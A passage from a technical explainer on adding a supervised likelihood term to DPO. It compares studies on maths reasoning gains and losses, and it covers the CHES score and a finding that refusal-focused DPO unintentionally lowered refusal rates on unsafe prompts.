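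The KL penalty also did about as well as the supervised loss on Stable Diffusion, with both improving the four scores by an average of 13.8%. This is consistent with the view that staying close to the pretrained model helped, whichever regularizer was used. Testing the effect of pessimism in particular would require a case where the two regularizers keep the model equally close to its starting point but give different quality.

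## Measured effects on reasoning and refusal

A supervised term usually changes chat scores by about two points. On maths problems, it has raised accuracy by more than ten points in one study and lowered it in another. Chat prompts have many acceptable answers, so when a chosen response loses probability, that probability often goes to another good response. Maths problems have few correct solutions, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unintentional Unalignment* that almost any such loss is harmful for them. They also found a similar problem in training models to refuse unsafe requests.

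### A large gain on maths problems

Pang and colleagues reported the gain from Iterative RPO. They trained Llama-2-70B-chat, a general chat model from Meta, on the roughly 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set, in rounds of four steps each.

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem, reasoning step by step before it gives a final answer.
2. A program checks the final answers. Correct solutions become candidates for the chosen response, along with the solution that a person wrote for the dataset. Incorrect ones become candidates for the rejected response.
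3. Pairing the candidates gives up to ten pairs per problem, or 55,000 to 60,000 in total. Problems without an incorrect solution drop out.
4. The model trains on the pairs with DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen solutions. A copy of the model from the start of the round serves as the reference policy.

The trained model then starts the next round on the same problems. Pang and colleagues sampled more randomly in the third and fourth rounds so that the improving model would still produce wrong solutions. They also ran the method on ARC-Challenge and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives test accuracy.

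| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO, one round | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO + term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO + term, round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| DPO + term, round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
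| DPO + term, round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

After one round of training on the same pairs, the model trained with the supervised likelihood term scored 11.3 points higher on GSM8K and 5.3 points higher on MATH than the model trained without it. Both gaps are more than six times the sampling error. The 2.0-point gap on ARC-Challenge is only 1.3 times the sampling error, and it shrinks to 1.3 points when the comparison uses the better of the two DPO runs.

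Supervised fine-tuning before DPO did not substitute for adding the supervised likelihood term to the loss. Fine-tuning first slightly lowered DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, and on MATH it brought DPO's score below that of the untrained model. With the term in the loss, GSM8K accuracy was 73.1% with or without prior fine-tuning.

The rise in GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 81.6% comes from the whole procedure, and only the first round includes a comparison without the supervised likelihood term. Fresh samples account for part of the later gains. Doubling the number of first-round pairs raised accuracy only to 74.8%, against 78.0% for a second round. The improvement per round shrank from 17.5 points to 0.5 as training continued on the same problems.

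### Regularization or imitation

On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, especially after supervised fine-tuning on them, while DPO with the supervised likelihood term raised it. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the difference in accuracy.

That explanation does not fit the MATH results. The log-probability of the chosen solutions rose slightly under plain DPO, so the likelihood term had no fall to prevent. Yet DPO left accuracy unchanged, while the combined loss raised it by 5.2 points.

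The gains from the separate losses suggest another explanation, that the combined loss roughly adds the gains of its two parts. On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions gained 9.6 points and DPO gained 6.2, a total of 15.8, while the combined loss gained 17.5. The separate gains add up to 7.0 points on ARC-Challenge, the same as the combined loss, and to 4.2 on MATH, where the combined loss gained 5.2.

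This would be expected if the term mainly taught the model to imitate correct solutions. A term that only restrained DPO would contribute little by itself. The weight Pang and colleagues gave the term also suggests imitation, since it is near the top of the published range when weights are converted to common units. Their result is strong evidence that the combined loss improves accuracy on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence that the term protects against overoptimization, because imitation alone could produce most of the gain.

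Nearly all of Pang and colleagues' preference pairs came from the model being trained, so both responses started out fairly probable. They say it is unclear whether the supervised likelihood term is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere, such as other models.

### A study in which the term lowered accuracy

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models to solve problems with a Python interpreter. In each of up to six turns, the model reasons and either answers or writes code, and the interpreter returns the code's output. Their version of DPO excludes this output from the loss because the model did not write it.

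They fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-7B for three epochs on about 510,000 solutions in this format, then ran three rounds of DPO, using the previous round's model as the reference policy each time. Adding the supervised term to this procedure lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy when they repeated the test on a model fine-tuned for only 100 steps.

| Starting point and benchmark | Before DPO | DPO | DPO + term |
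|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, up to three rounds, GSM8K | 77.5% | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, up to three rounds, MATH | 46.1% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| 100 steps of fine-tuning, one round, GSM8K | 50.8% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| 100 steps of fine-tuning, one round, MATH | 23.7% | 27.9% | 30.1% |

All four differences are between 1.5 and 2.4 times the sampling error. Results on the two benchmarks agree at each starting point, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but each score comes from a single training run.

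With full fine-tuning, the best model trained with the supervised likelihood term came from the second round. If the scores in the table are from that model, it was only 0.8 points behind plain DPO's second-round score of 82.5% on GSM8K and 0.2 points behind its 49.7% on MATH. Most of the gap would then have arisen in the third round, which added about 1.5 points on each benchmark for plain DPO and nothing for the run with the term.

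The supervised likelihood term raised the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses. At step 200 of the third round, the average log-probability of the chosen responses was −126 with the term and −166 without it, while that of the rejected responses was −222 with the term and −350 without it. The gap between chosen and rejected responses was therefore 96 with the term and 184 without it, as one would expect if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the term raises both.

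However, these log-probabilities are for different responses, because by the third round each run was training on solutions that its own earlier models had generated. A model that solves a problem in only a few ways assigns high probability to its own samples, so −126 may partly reflect a loss of variety.

Xiong and colleagues favor that interpretation, arguing that the term makes the model's outputs collapse toward a narrow set, which leaves later rounds with less informative pairs. Two other experiments fit this account. When they drew every solution from the current model, instead of drawing a third from the previous round's model, MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5%, the same as with the term. When they lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01, the model improved more in the first round but ended lower, at 81.7% on GSM8K and 50.1% on MATH. The link to output variety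 is an inference from these scores.

They also note that Liu and colleagues' theory treats the term as pessimism, which could explain why accuracy suffered on problems like those in training. Checking a final answer gives a fairly accurate reward, so there is little need for caution about it. In support of this explanation, they found that keeping the original fine-tuned model as the reference policy in every round, which also restrains the policy, lowered the final scores to 79.9% and 48.0%.

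### What could explain the conflict

| | Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 billion parameters, general chat training | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on maths with code |
| GSM8K accuracy before DPO | 55.6% | 77.5% |
| Format | One response | Up to six turns with a Python interpreter |
| Source of pairs | Current model, plus human solutions | Current and previous models |
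| Pairs per round | 55,000–60,000, same problems each round | 15,000–20,000, new problems each round |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rounds compared with and without the term | One | Up to three |

Both groups used β = 0.1, so β can't explain their different results. Xiong and colleagues tested only one of the other differences, the amount of fine-tuning before DPO, and found that it determined whether the term helped or hurt. They conclude that the term helps when the starting model is substantially undertrained for the task.

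A simple explanation is that a model that has seen half a million worked solutions has little left to learn from imitating more of them, so the supervised term loses its main benefit but still reduces variety. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions raised GSM8K accuracy by 9.6 points. Xiong and colleagues included a similar baseline, which fine-tuned their already trained Gemma model on its own correct solutions, and it gained only 1.7 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH.

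The test is flawed because Xiong and colleagues compared the undertrained models after one round and the well-trained ones after up to three. The term might help in the first round and hurt in later ones regardless of the starting point. Pang and colleagues' results can't rule this out because they did not run plain DPO beyond the first round. A cleaner design would run both starting points for three rounds, with and without the term, and score every round.

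The learning rate may matter too. Xiong and colleagues found that their models' reasoning collapsed within a few steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶, while DPO improved reasoning at 4 × 10⁻⁷ or below. Their best models usually appeared after 150 to 600 steps of 32 pairs, or at most about 19,000 pairs. Pang and colleagues used a rate between these two and allowed up to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 80,000 pairs. Plain DPO may have needed more regularization in Pang and colleagues' runs because it changed the model more. If so, a smaller learning rate might have recovered some of the 11.3 points without a supervised term.

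Neither group tested whether the term's effect depends on model size, the number of turns or the source of the pairs. Xiong and colleagues' results table has only one entry with the term for each starting point, so it doesn't show whether a smaller weight would have avoided the loss.

Results from other groups only partly support the idea that the term helps undertrained models. Liu and colleagues measured a GSM8K gain in a model that started at 45.4%, but the term did not help Cho and colleagues' small Qwen model, which scored even lower.

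The reasoning methods of 2025, such as SRFT and CHORD, also use the supervised loss mainly to teach correct solutions, but in reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

### How a model trained to say "No" learns to say "Yes"

Razin and colleagues studied why chosen responses lose probability and where that probability goes. In their simplest experiment, they used one-word answers to a single prompt that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on one pair of answers.

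When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most, a harmful shift that they call catastrophic displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Catastrophic displacement also occurred in base models that skipped the fine-tuning step, so the reference policy effect described earlier can't be the only cause.

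A language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. At each position it computes a hidden embedding, a vector that represents the prompt and the text so far, and scores each token by the inner product of the token's output vector with that embedding. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This raises the score of every token whose output vector points in that direction.

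If the two tokens have similar meanings, the difference between their vectors may have little to do with either token. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the "No" vector and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. The step therefore hardly raises the score of "No" directly, and it can favor unrelated or opposite words.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a one-token chosen response cannot lose probability when the hidden embedding is fixed. Each token then behaves as if it had its own adjustable score, as in the earlier three-response example. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect comes from an analysis of that setting, so Razin and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fully explain why chosen responses lose probability.

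### A score that predicts which pairs cause the loss

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure that a developer can compute before training. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition, in which the chosen response loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² is positive. For the gradient with respect to the output vectors, g⁺·g⁻ and ‖g⁺‖² are both weighted sums of inner products between hidden embeddings. The weights depend on the model's next-token probabilities and lie between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of the weights are positive and replaced them all with 1 to get the CHES score. Computing the score requires one pass through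 the data and no gradients.

The approximation worked well in their tests. They scored every pair in UltraFeedback for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained each model with DPO on each group separately. For all three models, the chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, in exactly the order of the ranking, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar. Neither the edit distance between the two responses, a measure proposed in the DPO-Positive paper, nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings alone predicted the drop in log-probability.

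The score depends heavily on length, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. Suppose every inner product is 1, the chosen response has 100 tokens, and the rejected one has 150. The score is then 100 · 150 − 100², or 5,000. With the lengths swapped, it is −7,500. Pairs with long rejected responses therefore look more dangerous, and a developer who dropped them would be selecting for length. Razin and colleagues avoided this by dividing the first part of the score by the product of the two lengths and the second part by the square of the chosen length, which makes both scores in the example zero.

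### Refusal training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

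DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved away from both refusals and toward compliant answers.

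They compared three remedies.

- Adding a supervised term to DPO prevented the fall in refusal rates.
- Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised refusal rates, and by more than the supervised term did.
- Training on responses that people had labelled, taken from a varied set of other models, also avoided the fall, and the chosen responses gained probability without a supervised term.

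Filtering the dataset to 15% of the pairs or fewer gave similar results. Above 15%, refusal rates fell again, as they did with the full dataset.

The comparison doesn't show that filtering beats the term in general. Most pairs left after filtering contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so the model learns the intended distinction directly from them. In this task, a developer could get much the same set by dropping pairs in which the judge gave both responses the same label. The score would be more useful for chat data, which has no such labels, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by it improves general instruction following.

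### Why similar pairs are hard for the term

When the chosen and rejected responses are similar, a supervised step on the chosen response also raises the probability of the rejected one. The preference loss pushes down the probability of both, and this push fades slowly. The supervised term has to counteract it for as long as it lasts, whereas filtering out similar pairs removes it.

The supervised term does little to preserve an answer that the model already gives almost every time, and becomes strong only after that answer has lost probability. Its gradient on a one-token answer's logit is fifty times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5, while the DPO gradient on the same logit does not shrink as the probability rises. Pairs that a model samples from itself often consist of such high-probability responses.

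In the refusal data, the anchor responses could also be wrong. In some pairs, both responses complied with the unsafe request, so a supervised term on the chosen response trains the model to give the better-written of the two. Razin and colleagues found that under plain DPO, training only on such pairs lowered refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of refusals. A supervised term can offset the drop from pairs of refusals by making refusals more likely, but on pairs without a refusal it makes compliance more likely. This may partly explain why filtering raised refusal rates further.
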